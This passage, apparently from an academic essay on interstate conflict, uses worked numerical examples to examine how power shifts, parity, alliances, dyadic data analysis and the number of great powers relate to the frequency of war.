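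Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.95 this year but only 0.6 from next year on. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year, and both sides care about the next ten years. If A fights now, it can expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 a year, or 8.5 in total. If it waits, from next year B can insist on 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year, which is what it could expect from fighting. A can then keep at most 0.7 a year. Even if B handed over the entire territory for the first year, A would get no more than 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 from peace, so it attacks. B would be willing to promise to demand less later, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

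A is the stronger state throughout this example, so B's rise can cause war even if B never catches up with A. B can also overtake A without causing war. If A's chance of winning falls from 0.55 to 0.45, war is worth 4.5 to A and peace could be worth up to 5.95, so the two states can reach an agreement. A shift is dangerous when it is large and sudden compared with the cost of war. Such a shift may well bring two states close to parity, so a study that records only their relative power in each year would confuse the effect of the shift with that of parity.

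### Measuring power

Researchers need a measure of power to test these ideas. Most use the Correlates of War Project's Composite Index of National Capability. It has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each component, the project calculates a state's share of the total for all states on its list. The index is the average of the six shares. Researchers compare two states by dividing one score by the other, or by calculating one state's share of their combined score.

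The data for the components vary in quality. The project has identifiable sources for about 95 per cent of its energy figures but only 44 per cent of its iron and steel figures. It has no quality codes for military personnel or spending, the components closest to fighting strength. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), any attempt to measure power runs into methodological difficulties because power has many dimensions.

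Because the index is built from shares, a newcomer can change the ratio between two older states. In a simplified index that averages only population and steel shares, state A has 60 per cent of the population and 20 per cent of the steel, while state B has 20 per cent of the population and 60 per cent of the steel. Both score 0.4. If a state that makes no steel but has as many people as all the others combined then joins the list, the population shares of A and B halve, their steel shares stay the same, and their scores become 0.25 and 0.35. B is now 1.4 times as powerful as A on the index, although neither state's population or steel output has changed. Real entries are rarely so lopsided, but India had a very large population and a small steel industry when it joined the list in 1947.

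*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) tested whether the ratio of capabilities predicts who prevails in a militarized dispute and found it barely better than random guessing. A score built from the same data with machine learning, called Dispute Outcome Expectations, did about ten times as well. The six components of the capability measure therefore do contain useful information, but a ratio of averages loses most of it.

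Military capability seems to matter more in wars. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of victory in interstate wars, and finds that capability is the most powerful and consistent of the three. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Carroll and Kenkel's result, because most disputes stop well short of war, and military strength is not much help in a dispute if the government has no intention of using it.

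*The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, describes a proposal by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz to improve the measure of power by using "surplus domestic product", a country's economic output minus what its people need for bare subsistence. A poor country of a hundred million people may have a large total output but little left over to pay for an army. A researcher may therefore class it as equal to a small rich country under one measure but not under another.

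Whether two states are equal in power also depends on where their power is compared, because strength declines with distance. Suppose that one state has 2 units of strength at home and another has 1, that they are 5,000 kilometres apart, and that each loses a tenth of its home strength for every 1,000 kilometres it travels. At the weaker state's border, each has 1 unit. At the stronger state's border, the stronger state has 2 units and the weaker has 0.5, a ratio of four to one. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that research on relative power has generally overlooked distance, and that there is still no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes.

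### What the tests find

Bremer found that pairs with a large difference in power went to war less often, and later researchers have mostly tried to explain this pattern.

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, starts from an ultimatum game in which a challenger makes one offer and a defender accepts it or fights. If the challenger knows the least that the defender will accept, it offers exactly that and there is no war. Reed's formal and statistical analyses both indicate that the two sides are most uncertain about each other's limits when their power is nearly equal, and that this uncertainty makes conflict more likely.

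The winner of a war is hardest to predict when both sides have an even chance, but two states that both know their chances are 50:50 can still reach a bargain. They can divide the territory in half, just as two people can agree to share a prize instead of tossing a coin for it. Reed's argument holds only if equality also makes it harder to know what the other side would settle for. That may happen when small errors about armies and alliances are enough to change which side looks stronger.

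*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* argues for the opposite effect, saying that states are on average more cautious when the result of a war is harder to foresee. It also criticises the use of relative capabilities as a stand-in for uncertainty. If this criticism is right, a link between parity and conflict is weak evidence on whether uncertainty causes war.

The size of the two states may matter more than the balance of power between them. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) applies to conflict the gravity model, which originally described movement and trade between cities. In this model, two places interact more the larger they are and the closer they are to each other, which implies that large states close to each other face the highest risk of conflict. Hegre argues that size and distance together have a stronger relationship with conflict than any other factor that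 studies of pairs have identified, and that most of these studies do not properly account for size.

Hegre also finds that unequal pairs seem less prone to conflict. But when one state becomes more powerful, the pair becomes both less equal and more powerful overall. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling one state's power raises the risk of conflict by 60 per cent by making the pair more powerful and cuts it by 20 per cent by making the pair less equal. The risk would then rise by 28 per cent (1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28). Hegre's results also suggest that a one-sided increase in power raises the risk on balance.

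This finding makes it hard to recommend preponderance as a route to peace. Comparing unequal pairs with equal ones in a dataset does not show the effect of making a pair unequal. A state could also create inequality by disarming, in which case its smaller size and the inequality would both reduce the estimated risk, but few governments would choose to be the weaker side.

Two other studies come closer to testing Powell's idea about power and benefits. Carroll and Kenkel used their new measure to repeat an analysis that Reed and other colleagues published in 2008. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had most of the power. *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* examines territorial claims. When the weaker state holds the disputed land, an increase in the stronger state's power makes it more likely that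 one of them will start a conflict.

These results support Powell over both of the older theories, at least where the stronger state has less than it could take. The evidence from territorial claims is particularly useful because we can observe who holds the land, while in most quarrels each side's share of the benefits is much harder to judge. A government's dissatisfaction is also easier to recognise after it has started a war, which makes it tempting to attribute every war to a gap between power and benefits.

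### Gibler's explanation

*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (Gibler 2017) argues that parity and conflict both result from how, when and where states enter the international system, and that parity does not cause conflict. States tend to enter in clusters of neighbours, as most of Spanish America did in the nineteenth century and much of Africa did around 1960. Neighbours that enter together also tend to develop in similar ways, so they start out with roughly equal capabilities. Since capabilities change slowly, they remain roughly equal for a long time. These neighbours also start out with unsettled borders, which they fight over.

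Some invented figures show how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose there are 100 pairs of new neighbours, each with a 2 per cent yearly risk of a dispute, and 900 other pairs, each with a risk of 0.1 per cent. Power has no effect on risk in either group, but 60 per cent of the new neighbours are nearly equal in power, compared with 20 per cent of the other pairs. Together, the groups contain 240 nearly equal pairs, with an average risk of 0.58 per cent, and 760 unequal pairs, with an average risk of 0.2 per cent. The nearly equal pairs appear almost three times as likely to have a dispute, only because a larger share of them are new neighbours.

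Gibler tests the argument by taking the usual statistical models and adding measures of the conditions under which states entered the system. The relationship between parity and the onset of militarized disputes then disappears. He also finds no relationship between parity and war. If the ratio of two states' capabilities barely changes, most pairs that are equal now have always been roughly equal, so comparing them with unequal pairs is a weak test of what happens when one state overtakes another.

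Gibler's result is a serious problem for the claim that parity in general is dangerous, but it doesn't rule out every effect of power. If two new states cannot settle their border partly because neither is strong enough to impose one, equality is part of the reason why the conditions at entry are dangerous. A model that controls for those conditions may remove some of the effect of equality. If the capability ratio is as uninformative as Carroll and Kenkel find, a study that uses it may also miss a real effect of relative power on conflict, even a large one.

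Gibler and Powell may also be describing the same problem. A border that a departing empire drew, or that nobody has marked on the ground, has little to do with the relative strength of the new states on either side. In Powell's terms, the division of territory (q) is arbitrary, so it may be far from the distribution of power (p). In both accounts, the risk of war that comes with a new state depends on what it inherits and from whom, which a count of states does not record.

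### How many pairs are nearly equal

If parity does change the risk, we can't work out the number of dangerous pairs from the number of actors alone. Ten actors always make 45 pairs. For three distributions of power, the table shows how many of these pairs are nearly equal, meaning that the stronger actor has at most 1.5 times the power of the weaker. The last column excludes only pairs in which one actor has an overwhelming advantage of ten to one or more.

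| Distribution of power among ten actors | Pairs within a ratio of 1.5 | Pairs below a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 45 | 45 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 15 | 44 |
| Each has twice the power of the next | 0 | 24 |

In the second row, the second actor has half the power of the first, the third has one third, and so on. The first actor has no near-equal, but the sixth is close enough in power to the seventh, eighth and ninth to fall within the ratio. Most near-equal pairs are therefore among the weaker actors, whose wars would usually be smaller.

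Suppose near-equal pairs carry three times the risk of other pairs, as power transition theory might suggest. If an unequal pair has a risk of 1, the total risk is 135 when all ten actors are equal, 75 when power is proportional to 1/rank, and 45 when each actor has twice the power of the next. If near-equality instead cuts a pair's risk to a third, as balance-of-power theory might suggest, the totals are 15, 35 and 45. The order of the three distributions by total risk is reversed, although each has ten actors and 45 pairs.

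The distribution of power also affects how fast the number of near-equal pairs grows. When power is proportional to 1/rank, going from ten actors to twenty raises the number of near-equal pairs from 15 to 63, about the same fourfold increase as in the number of all pairs. When each actor has 1.2 times the power of the next, the number rises only from 17 to 37, because each actor is nearly equal only to the two above it and the two below. In that case, the number of near-equal pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of actors.

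That second pattern cannot continue for long. With 192 actors, each 1.2 times as powerful as the next, the strongest would have more than a thousand trillion times the power of the weakest. In practice, newcomers have to fit into a limited range. If the strongest has at most a million times the power of the weakest, we can divide the range into 35 bands, each narrow enough that any two actors in it differ in power by a factor of at most 1.5. No matter how 192 actors are spread across the bands, at least 435 pairs will be in the same band. With 384 actors the minimum is 1,915, more than four times as many. Inequality can therefore greatly reduce the number of near-equal pairs, but in a large enough system that number still grows roughly with the square of n.

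Near-equality in power affects the risk of war only between states that can reach each other. The number of land borders grows at most in proportion to the number of states, so the number of neighbouring pairs with nearly equal power does too. If Gibler is right that states enter the international system in clusters of similar neighbours, a large share of those borders will separate near-equals, but there will still be far fewer such pairs than the square of the number of states suggests.

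Hegre's emphasis on size leads to a different total. In the simplest gravity model, a pair's risk is proportional to the product of the two states' power. If n equal states share a fixed amount of power, each has 1/n of it, and each pair's product is 1/n². Multiplying by the number of pairs gives a total risk proportional to ½(1 − 1/n), which rises less with each added state and levels off, as conflict does in Alesina and Spolaore's model. If each new state instead brings as much power as each existing state has, no pair becomes weaker, and the total grows with the number of pairs.

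## Alliances, joint wars and pairs that are not independent

Britain declared war on Germany in September 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland. The distance between the two countries was the same as a month earlier, and the balance of power between them had hardly changed. Jackson and Nei find that 40 per cent of interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, including some of the deadliest, involved more than two countries. The simplest version of the counting argument does not account for this, because it gives each pair of states its own risk of war, whatever happens in other pairs.

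### One war, many pairs

If one side has *a* states and the other has *b*, the war makes *a* × *b* warring pairs, so ten against ten makes 100. The 155 pairs that Harrison and Wolf count in the Second World War outnumber all 95 wars on Clauset's list for 1823 to 2003. Harrison and Wolf defend including pairs that never fought by pointing out that allies could pool their resources. An American lorry sent to the Soviet army, for example, could end up facing Finnish troops. That is a fair reason to place Finland and the United States on opposite sides, but not to count a separate war between them.

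Cranmer and Desmarais (2015), in *A Critique of Dyadic Design*, note that the two world wars count as more than 500 wars when divided into pairs of states, over half of all the twentieth-century wars counted this way. A pair-by-pair study of that century's wars is therefore mostly a study of these two conflicts.

Counting pairs can also produce a scaling exponent of 2 without any increase in the number of wars. Suppose there is one war every two years however many states exist, and each side always includes a tenth of them. With 20 states, each war is two against two and makes four warring pairs. With 200 states, each war is twenty against twenty and makes 400. Multiplying the number of states by ten therefore multiplies the number of warring pairs by a hundred, as the counting argument predicts.

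In 1914 the king's declaration of war committed the whole British Empire. In 1939 Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa entered the war as separate states, so Britain and these four dominions formed five pairs with Germany, where the empire had formed one. Harrison and Wolf's rising series counts pairs in dispute, so some of the rise may come from larger coalitions. Comparing it with a series that counts each dispute once would show how much.

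### The same risk in larger blocks

Twenty actors make 190 pairs. If each pair has a 0.5 per cent risk of war each year, the expected number of warring pairs is 0.95. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one war in a year is 1 − 0.995^190, or 61 per cent.

Suppose instead that the 190 pairs are divided into 19 blocks of ten, and that each block has a 0.5 per cent risk of a war in which all ten pairs fight. Each pair is as likely to be at war as before, so the expected number of warring pairs is still 0.95. But the chance of at least one war in a year falls to 1 − 0.995^19, or about 9 per cent. The table also includes a case with two blocks of 95 pairs, each close to the 100 pairs in a war of ten states against ten.

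| How wars arrive | Chance of some war in a year | Warring pairs in an average war year | Chance of a decade without war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 61% | 1.5 | 0.007% |
| Blocks of 10 pairs | 9% | 10.5 | 39% |
| Blocks of 95 pairs | 1% | 95 | 90% |

Ten peaceful years would be strong evidence against a risk of 0.5 per cent per pair if wars came one pair at a time. If wars came in blocks of 95 pairs, ten peaceful years would be expected even at that risk, so they would be almost no evidence about it. With blocks of ten, the yearly number of warring pairs has ten times the variance it would have if pairs went to war separately, so a researcher needs ten times as many years of data to estimate the risk equally well.

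Whether war becomes more frequent as the number of actors grows depends on the size of the blocks. Forty actors make 780 pairs. If each block still contains ten pairs, there are 78 blocks, and the chance of war in a year rises from 9 per cent to 32. If the blocks grow to about 41 pairs each, there are still 19 blocks, and the chance stays at 9 per cent. In both cases the expected number of warring pairs is about four times what it was. More actors can thus mean more frequent wars, or larger wars at the same frequency, and the number of pairs alone does not determine which.

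### How wars spread and how alliances deter

The First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Russia mobilised in support of Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and then on Russia's ally France. Britain entered the war when Germany invaded Belgium, which was neutral but lay on the German army's route to France.

Borders and alliances spread war in different ways. In Starr's terms, a border with a country at war provides the opportunity to fight, because armies, refugees and supply lines are close by. An alliance provides the willingness, because a government that abandons one ally will find it harder to keep the others. A state that borders a country at war and is also allied with one has both, so it should be especially likely to join.

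It is harder to say how much of this the treaties cause, because governments tend to sign treaties with countries they would want to help anyway. Britain had no treaty that obliged it to defend France in 1914, but fought beside France for four years. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but stayed out in 1914 and joined the other side the next year.

Alliances can also deter war by making any war larger. Suppose there are two groups of three states, and each of the nine pairs with one state from each group has a 1 per cent risk of war a year. Without alliances, we expect 0.09 wars a year, each between one pair. Now suppose that each group forms an alliance whose members always fight together, and that fear of the larger war cuts the risk of any pair starting one by two-thirds. The expected number of wars falls to 0.03 a year, but each war involves all nine pairs, so the expected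 number of warring pairs rises to 0.27. A researcher would therefore conclude that alliances reduce war if they counted wars, but increase it if they counted warring pairs. Deterrence would have to cut the risk ninefold to keep the number of warring pairs from rising.

The evidence on deterrence is less solid than the size of the datasets suggests. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) studied alliances and the likelihood of conflict using about 585,000 observations from 1816 to 2000. In *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021) recalculated the study's main estimate to account for the fact that pairs with a country in common are not independent. The margin of error grew by 69 per cent and the estimate was no longer statistically significant, though the effect may still be real.

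### Why alliances keep shifting

Jackson and Nei use a model to explain why alliances might fail to keep the peace even when every government calculates correctly. In the model, countries can coordinate an attack or a defence only through alliances. A country is vulnerable if another country and some of that country's allies could together defeat it and those of its own allies that stay out of the attack. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times that of the defenders, so defence has the advantage when γ is above 1.

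Winning a war is always worthwhile in the basic model, and alliances cost a little to maintain. A network of alliances is "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

- no country is vulnerable;
- no two countries could make a third one vulnerable by forming a new alliance;
- each partner in every alliance would become vulnerable if it dropped that alliance.

Suppose there are four equally strong countries, with A allied to B and C allied to D, and neither attack nor defence has an advantage (γ = 1). If C and D attack A, B helps defend it, and two countries cannot defeat two. If A dropped B, it would face C and D alone and lose, so the alliance is worth keeping. The first and third conditions therefore hold. But if B and C form an alliance, B can join C and D against A, which has no other ally to defend it.

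The argument also holds when the countries are unequal. Suppose that A and B are allies in any network that meets the first and third conditions. Because A needs the alliance, there must be some country C that, together with its allies, could defeat A if B did not defend it. C and B cannot already be allies, because then B could join the attack and A would already be vulnerable. So C and B can form a new alliance and defeat A together, which violates the second condition.

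Therefore, no network with any alliances can be war-stable, whatever the countries' strengths and however large the advantage of attack or defence. A world without alliances is stable only if the weakest country could hold off any two others together, which might be possible in principle if every country had nuclear weapons. A world in which every country is allied to every other is also unstable, because either all the others could jointly defeat some country, or every country is so secure that it has no use for its allies.

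Instability here means that some government always has a reason to change its alliances, which is not quite the same as war. The result also assumes that governments drop any alliance they do not need and attack whenever they can win. Real governments keep redundant allies out of habit or caution, and B might wonder whether C and D would turn on it next.

Adding trade to the model gives governments another reason to keep an alliance. Each new partner brings smaller gains from trade than the one before, so each country has a best number of partners, which Jackson and Nei call d*. Countries now keep more allies than they need for defence, and the extra allies help to protect them. If the spoils of conquering a country are worth no more than twice the net gain from the last trading partner, none of the country's partners has a reason to attack it. An attack needs at least two countries, so each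 gets at most half the spoils and loses at least as much in trade.

When all countries are equally strong, any network in which each has d* partners is then stable if

γ ≥ (d* + 1)/(d* − 1)

With three partners each, γ must be at least 2, so defenders must be able to hold off attackers twice as strong as themselves. With ten partners, a γ of 1.22 is enough.

Peace is also possible when the spoils of war are large, as long as a country's partners are not too closely linked to one another. If each country has ten partners and no two countries share more than two, a γ of 1.57 makes the network stable however large the spoils. An attacker then has few partners in common with its target, so it cannot turn many of the target's partners against it.

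### What Jackson and Nei's data support

The history of alliances largely matches the model's predictions. Between 1816 and 1950, the average country had 2.5 alliances, and an alliance had a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five years. After 1950, the average rose to 10.5 alliances and the five-year survival rate to 95 per cent.

The average country has more allies partly because there are more countries to ally with. By the Correlates of War count, the number of states averaged about 44 in the earlier period and 141 in the later one. The average country was therefore allied with about 6 per cent of the others before 1950 and between 7 and 8 per cent afterwards. (Without the 1940s, when most countries belonged to one of two wartime blocs, the earlier figure is about 4 per cent.) In the model, a country's protection depends on how many allies it has, so the fourfold rise is still the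 relevant one. But the share of pairs that were allied rose much less.

Trends like these cannot separate the effect of trade from that of everything else that changed after 1950, so Jackson and Nei also compare pairs of countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other from 1950 to 2000. Pairs that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, were less likely to be at war. Taken literally, their equation implies that a typical difference in trade between pairs lowers the odds of war by a factor of almost 30 million. That figure is not credible, and it probably arises because the few neighbours at war traded almost nothing.

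War also stops trade, and Jackson and Nei try to account for this by using the previous year's trade and looking only at the first year of each war. The table shows how robust their results are when the margins of error allow for correlation between observations of the same pair in different years.

| Estimate | Treating pair-years as independent | Allowing for repeated observations of a pair |
|---|---|---|
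| Being at war, trade in the same year | Significant | Significant |
| Being at war, trade in the year before | Significant | Not significant |
| First year of war, trade in the same year | Significant | Not significant |
| First year of war, trade in the year before | Significant | Not significant |

The only estimate that remains significant is the one most likely to measure the effect of war on trade. The results for individual countries are similar. Countries that trade more with their allies are at war less often, but this relationship is no longer significant when Jackson and Nei compare each country only with itself in other years, which also cuts the sample from 6,760 observations to 1,464. Jackson and Nei say that the data are consistent with the model but that this does not prove causation.

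### When three states bargain

A third state can also prevent a bargain. Powell's two states could always find a division that both preferred to fighting if each knew the other's cost of war. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that three states cannot always do so. War can then be rational even if every state has complete information and can commit to an agreement.

An example simpler than Gallop's model shows how this can happen. Three equal states divide territory worth 1. Any two of them can defeat the third and take everything, but a war destroys a tenth of the value, leaving the winners 0.9 to share. Each pair will therefore prefer peace only if its two members already hold at least 0.9 between them. Adding up this requirement for all three pairs counts each state's share twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.35, but they total only 1. However the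 territory is divided, some pair can do better by attacking the third state.

Peace would be safe in this example only if war destroyed at least a third of the territory's value. With five equal states, any three of which can defeat the other two, war would have to destroy at least two-fifths. In this respect, having more states makes peace harder to secure, but only because they can form alliances, which a calculation based on separate pairs leaves out. Real states also have reasons to hesitate that the example leaves out. The two winners have to divide the spoils, and once the third state is gone, the weaker winner has no possible ally against the stronger.

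### Too many observations from too few countries

Most statistical studies of war use dyad-years, and researchers have argued for two decades about whether they should. Croco and Teo (2005), in *Assessing the Dyadic Approach to Interstate Conflict Processes*, pointed to coalitions, economic sanctions and the expansion of wars as cases the method handles badly.

Treating pairs as independent can make estimates look more precise than they are. The United States belongs to almost 200 pairs, and a new president may change its relations in all of them at once. Suppose a researcher averages a measure of hostility over 100 of these pairs. The measure has a variance of 1 in each pair, and half of that variance comes from American policy. If the pairs were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.1, but the true standard error is 0.71. The American half is the same in every pair,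 so averaging doesn't reduce it, and adding another 100 partners would barely lower the standard error.

Erikson, Pinto and Rader (2014), in *Dyadic Analysis in International Relations*, tested how much this matters, using the claim that democracies trade more with each other. Their data had about 120,000 dyad-years, but these came from only 69 countries, which make 2,346 pairs. They shuffled the countries' democracy records at random, which removes any real connection with trade, and ran the standard test on 1,000 shuffled datasets. With the false alarm rate set at 10 per cent, the test should have found a connection in about 10 per cent of the datasets. It found one in 60 to 94 per cent, depending on the model. The usual remedy, which allows for repeated observations of the same pair, still left false alarms in 52 to 93 per cent. Jackson and Nei use the same remedy, so even their more cautious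 margins of error are probably too small.

Even so, the real link between democracy and trade was stronger than almost all the accidental ones, so the original conclusion held. It seems common for conclusions to hold in this way. Carlson and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies published in the journal *International Organization* between 2014 and early 2020, none of which had corrected its main results for pairs that share a country. The correction made margins of error about 1.7 times as large on average, but two-thirds of the significant findings remained significant. In the eleven studies of security, margins of error were 1.5 times as large and about three-quarters of the significant findings remained significant.

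The correction covers only pairs with a country in common, so these figures are a lower bound on the problem. An alliance between two states can also prompt two of their rivals to ally, even though the two pairs have no country in common.

### When the pair is the wrong unit

Wider margins of error do not help if the estimate itself is wrong. Cranmer and Desmarais show this by simulating 500 worlds of 25 states, in which governments tend to sanction states that others are already sanctioning. They then add a measure of shared interests, which is higher when two states are under sanctions from the same countries but has no effect on who sanctions whom. An ordinary analysis of pairs wrongly finds an effect of shared interests 10 to 15 percentage points more often than a model that includes the tendency to join existing sanctions, because it attributes sanctions to a feature of the pair when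 they result from other states' sanctions on the target.

Network models, which Cranmer and Desmarais recommend, treat the whole pattern of relations as one observation and estimate how each relation depends on others. But in the same experiment, a network model that included the wrong kind of dependence did about as badly as the ordinary analysis.

Cranmer and Desmarais accept that analyzing pairs can be adequate if each relation depends only on what other states did earlier, and the researcher includes those earlier events. Britain declared war on Germany two days after Germany invaded Poland, so this might work with daily data. Yearly data place both events in 1939 and don't show which came first.

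Poast (2010), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, argues that researchers should study large wars and alliances as groups of states, and uses simulations to show the bias that comes from splitting them into pairs. *Reassessing the democratic advantage in interstate wars using k-adic datasets* (2018) points out that the same bias can distort findings about who wins wars. If ten democracies together defeat one dictatorship, a dataset of pairs records ten democratic victories.

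Taking groups seriously creates a difficulty for the counting argument. Twenty states make 190 pairs, but if any set of states can fight any other, they make about 1.7 billion possible two-sided wars. In general the number is

(3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1)/2

because each state can be on one side, on the other or neutral, and both sides need at least one member. Each additional state roughly triples it. If the number of wars followed the number of possible wars, it would have grown beyond all measure since 1816. Since nearly all of these wars have a negligible chance of happening, their number tells us nothing about how many to expect.

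Diehl and Wright (2016), in *A conditional defense of the dyadic approach*, reply that every unit of analysis simplifies, and that the pair is still useful for many questions about conflict. That seems right for the outbreak of war. Sixty per cent of the wars in Jackson and Nei's data never involved more than two countries, and many of the larger ones began between two. A researcher studying how wars start can count only the original belligerents and treat the decision to join as a separate question. The pairs are still not fully independent, but a world war is no longer counted hundreds of times. The defence is weaker for studying how large wars become, which by definition depends on third parties.

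Even Cranmer and Desmarais suspect that many conclusions drawn from pairs are correct. In earlier work, they found that two states fighting the same enemy are unlikely to be fighting each other, and that alliances tend to form groups in which every state is allied with every other. These patterns limit how many pairs can be at war at once. In a war of ten states against ten, only 100 of the 190 pairs are on opposite sides. Even if all 192 states of 2003 joined a single two-sided war, only about half of their 18,336 pairs could be at war.

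In *Balance correlations, agentic zeros, and networks*, Dekker, Krackhardt and colleagues (2024) tested sayings such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" on relations between states from 1816 to 2007. They found strong evidence for only one of these sayings, and the strength of such patterns varied between eras. Neutrality also mattered. A government whose friend quarrels with a third state can avoid taking sides by having little to do with that state, which Dekker and colleagues treat as a choice rather than a missing relationship. Some of the thousands of pairs that never fight may therefore be at peace because one state is staying out of its friend's quarrel with the other.

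## The number of great powers and of nuclear-armed states

A government can watch only a few rivals closely at a time. If the risk of war between two states depends on how much attention they give each other, that risk should change as other states enter the system, and the counting argument's assumption that it is fixed is wrong. Political scientists have debated this mainly in terms of polarity, the number of dominant powers in a system. A system is unipolar if it has one dominant power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has several.

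### Divided attention

Deutsch and Singer expected war to become less frequent and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many. Part of their argument was that a state has to divide its attention among its rivals, so in a system of n powers it can give each of its n − 1 rivals, on average, only 1/(n − 1) of its attention.

Suppose that the risk of war in a pair is proportional to this share, so that it equals c/(n − 1) a year for some constant c. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives

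total risk = n(n − 1)/2 × c/(n − 1) = cn/2

If each power divides a fixed amount of attention among its rivals, doubling the number of powers doubles the number of wars, so the scaling exponent is 1 instead of 2. For the number of wars to stay constant, the risk per pair would have to fall in proportion to 1/(n(n − 1)), where n is the number of powers, or roughly fourfold each time n doubles.

A fall of about that size would occur if war needed attention from both sides and the risk depended on the product of their shares of attention. The risk per pair would then be c/(n − 1)², and the total risk would be cn/(2(n − 1)), which falls from c with two powers to just over half of c with many. Whether more powers bring more war therefore depends on whether one attentive government is enough to start a war, which is hard to observe.

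Deutsch and Singer themselves assume that a state moves towards armed conflict with another only if it gives that state some minimum percentage of its external attention. If the minimum is 10 per cent, no state can have more than ten serious rivals, so n states form at most 5n pairs able to fight, and the exponent is again about 1. If every state divided its attention evenly, war would become impossible once there were twelve states, because each would give any other only 9 per cent of its attention. But governments do not divide their attention evenly. India, for example, did not become noticeably less interested in Pakistan when South Sudan became a state.

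If states divided their attention evenly among all the others, that would explain part of the fall in the rate of war per pair since 1816. As the number of states rose from 23 to 192, the share of attention each state gave to any other would have fallen from 1/22 to 1/191, or nearly ninefold, while the rate of war per pair fell about seventy-twofold. Geography also accounted for a factor of about eight. Multiplying the two factors would explain nearly all of the fall, but it would count much of the same effect twice, since governments ignore distant states partly because they cannot fight them.

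Deutsch and Singer also thought that divided attention would make arms races less likely to escalate. Suppose that each year a government adds 30 cents to its arms budget for every dollar its rival spends, and cuts 20 cents for every dollar it already spends, because arms are expensive. Two equal rivals then increase their spending by 10 per cent a year. If there are four equal states and each divides its attention evenly among the other three, it adds only 10 cents for every dollar that any one of them spends. If only two of the four arm, their spending shrinks by 10 per cent a year. If all four arm, each reacts to three rivals at 10 cents apiece, and spending grows by 10 per cent a year, as fast as it did with two states.

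They also argue that with several powers, a government's opponent on one issue can be its ally on another. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for example, fought on opposite sides in Yemen in the 1960s but were both hostile to Israel. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* adds that a system with more than two camps has states in the middle that can act as go-betweens, as France did when it offered Paris for talks between the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. But Wayman points out that governments can exploit such overlapping quarrels. The Soviet Union won favour with militant Arab governments, despite their dislike of communism, by arming them against Israel. It thus inflamed the Arab-Israeli conflict to gain ground in the Cold War.

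### Waltz's case for two powers

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of bipolarity, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In Wayman's summary, Waltz argued that governments with many rivals to watch are more likely to miscalculate, and that miscalculation leads to war. Waltz also thought the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace because each could retaliate after a nuclear attack and was strong enough to restrain its allies. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them give it up.

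The same arithmetic can include Waltz's point about miscalculation. If the risk in each pair is proportional to the number of rivals each power has to watch, it equals c(n − 1). The total risk is then cn(n − 1)²/2, which grows with the cube of the number of powers, faster than under the counting argument. The table compares the four assumptions, with the total risk for two powers set at 1.

| Assumption about the risk per pair | Two powers | Four powers | Eight powers |
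|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with the attention of both sides | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Falls with the attention of one side | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays constant | 1 | 6 | 28 |
| Rises with the number of rivals to watch | 1 | 18 | 196 |

More than one of these effects may be at work. A government that pays little attention to another state is less likely to start a dispute with it, but more likely to misread a warning from it. On balance, limited attention could make war more or less likely, and the effect may well differ between a sudden crisis, when misreading matters most, and a slow build-up of hostility, which needs sustained attention.

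Waltz's evidence is also weak because the Cold War is its only bipolar period, and both powers had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it. Five states with nuclear arsenals that could survive a first strike might deter one another just as well, in which case the peace between the superpowers is evidence for deterrence rather than bipolarity. Waltz's argument about restraining allies does depend on the number of powers, because a great power that is one of several may need its allies to survive and so cannot easily abandon them.

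### Counting powers, poles and wars

Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, compared regional systems of states in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, which had rival political units before its unification. He took his data on wars from the lists of Lewis Fry Richardson and Quincy Wright, and used factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. The number of members, the degree of multipolarity and the incidence of war fell into the same group.

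This result fits the counting argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of states from that of the number of leading powers. If systems with many members also tend to have several leading powers, the additional wars could be among the small states and have nothing to do with polarity. Haas concluded that bipolarity brings "fewer but longer wars". Wayman thinks this conclusion may reflect impressionistic coding, because Haas classified whole historical systems without saying whether he was judging their power or their alliances.

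In 1975 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita came closer to directly testing the counting argument. According to Wayman, Bueno de Mesquita grouped all the world's states into poles by their alliances and calculated the number of pairs of poles, using the same formula as for pairs of states. In the twentieth century, this number had a correlation of 0.32 with the amount of war in the following five years, which means it accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in war. An increase in the number of pairs over the previous five years had a correlation of 0.52, accounting for about 27 per cent.

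Wayman objects to how this method counts poles. For 1960, it counts Finland and Mongolia together as one pole, alongside ten others. This cluster raised the number of pairs of poles from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO to the same ten would have. The count also grows with the number of countries in the world. The 1950s were one of the four most multipolar decades by Bueno de Mesquita's measure, but the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's.

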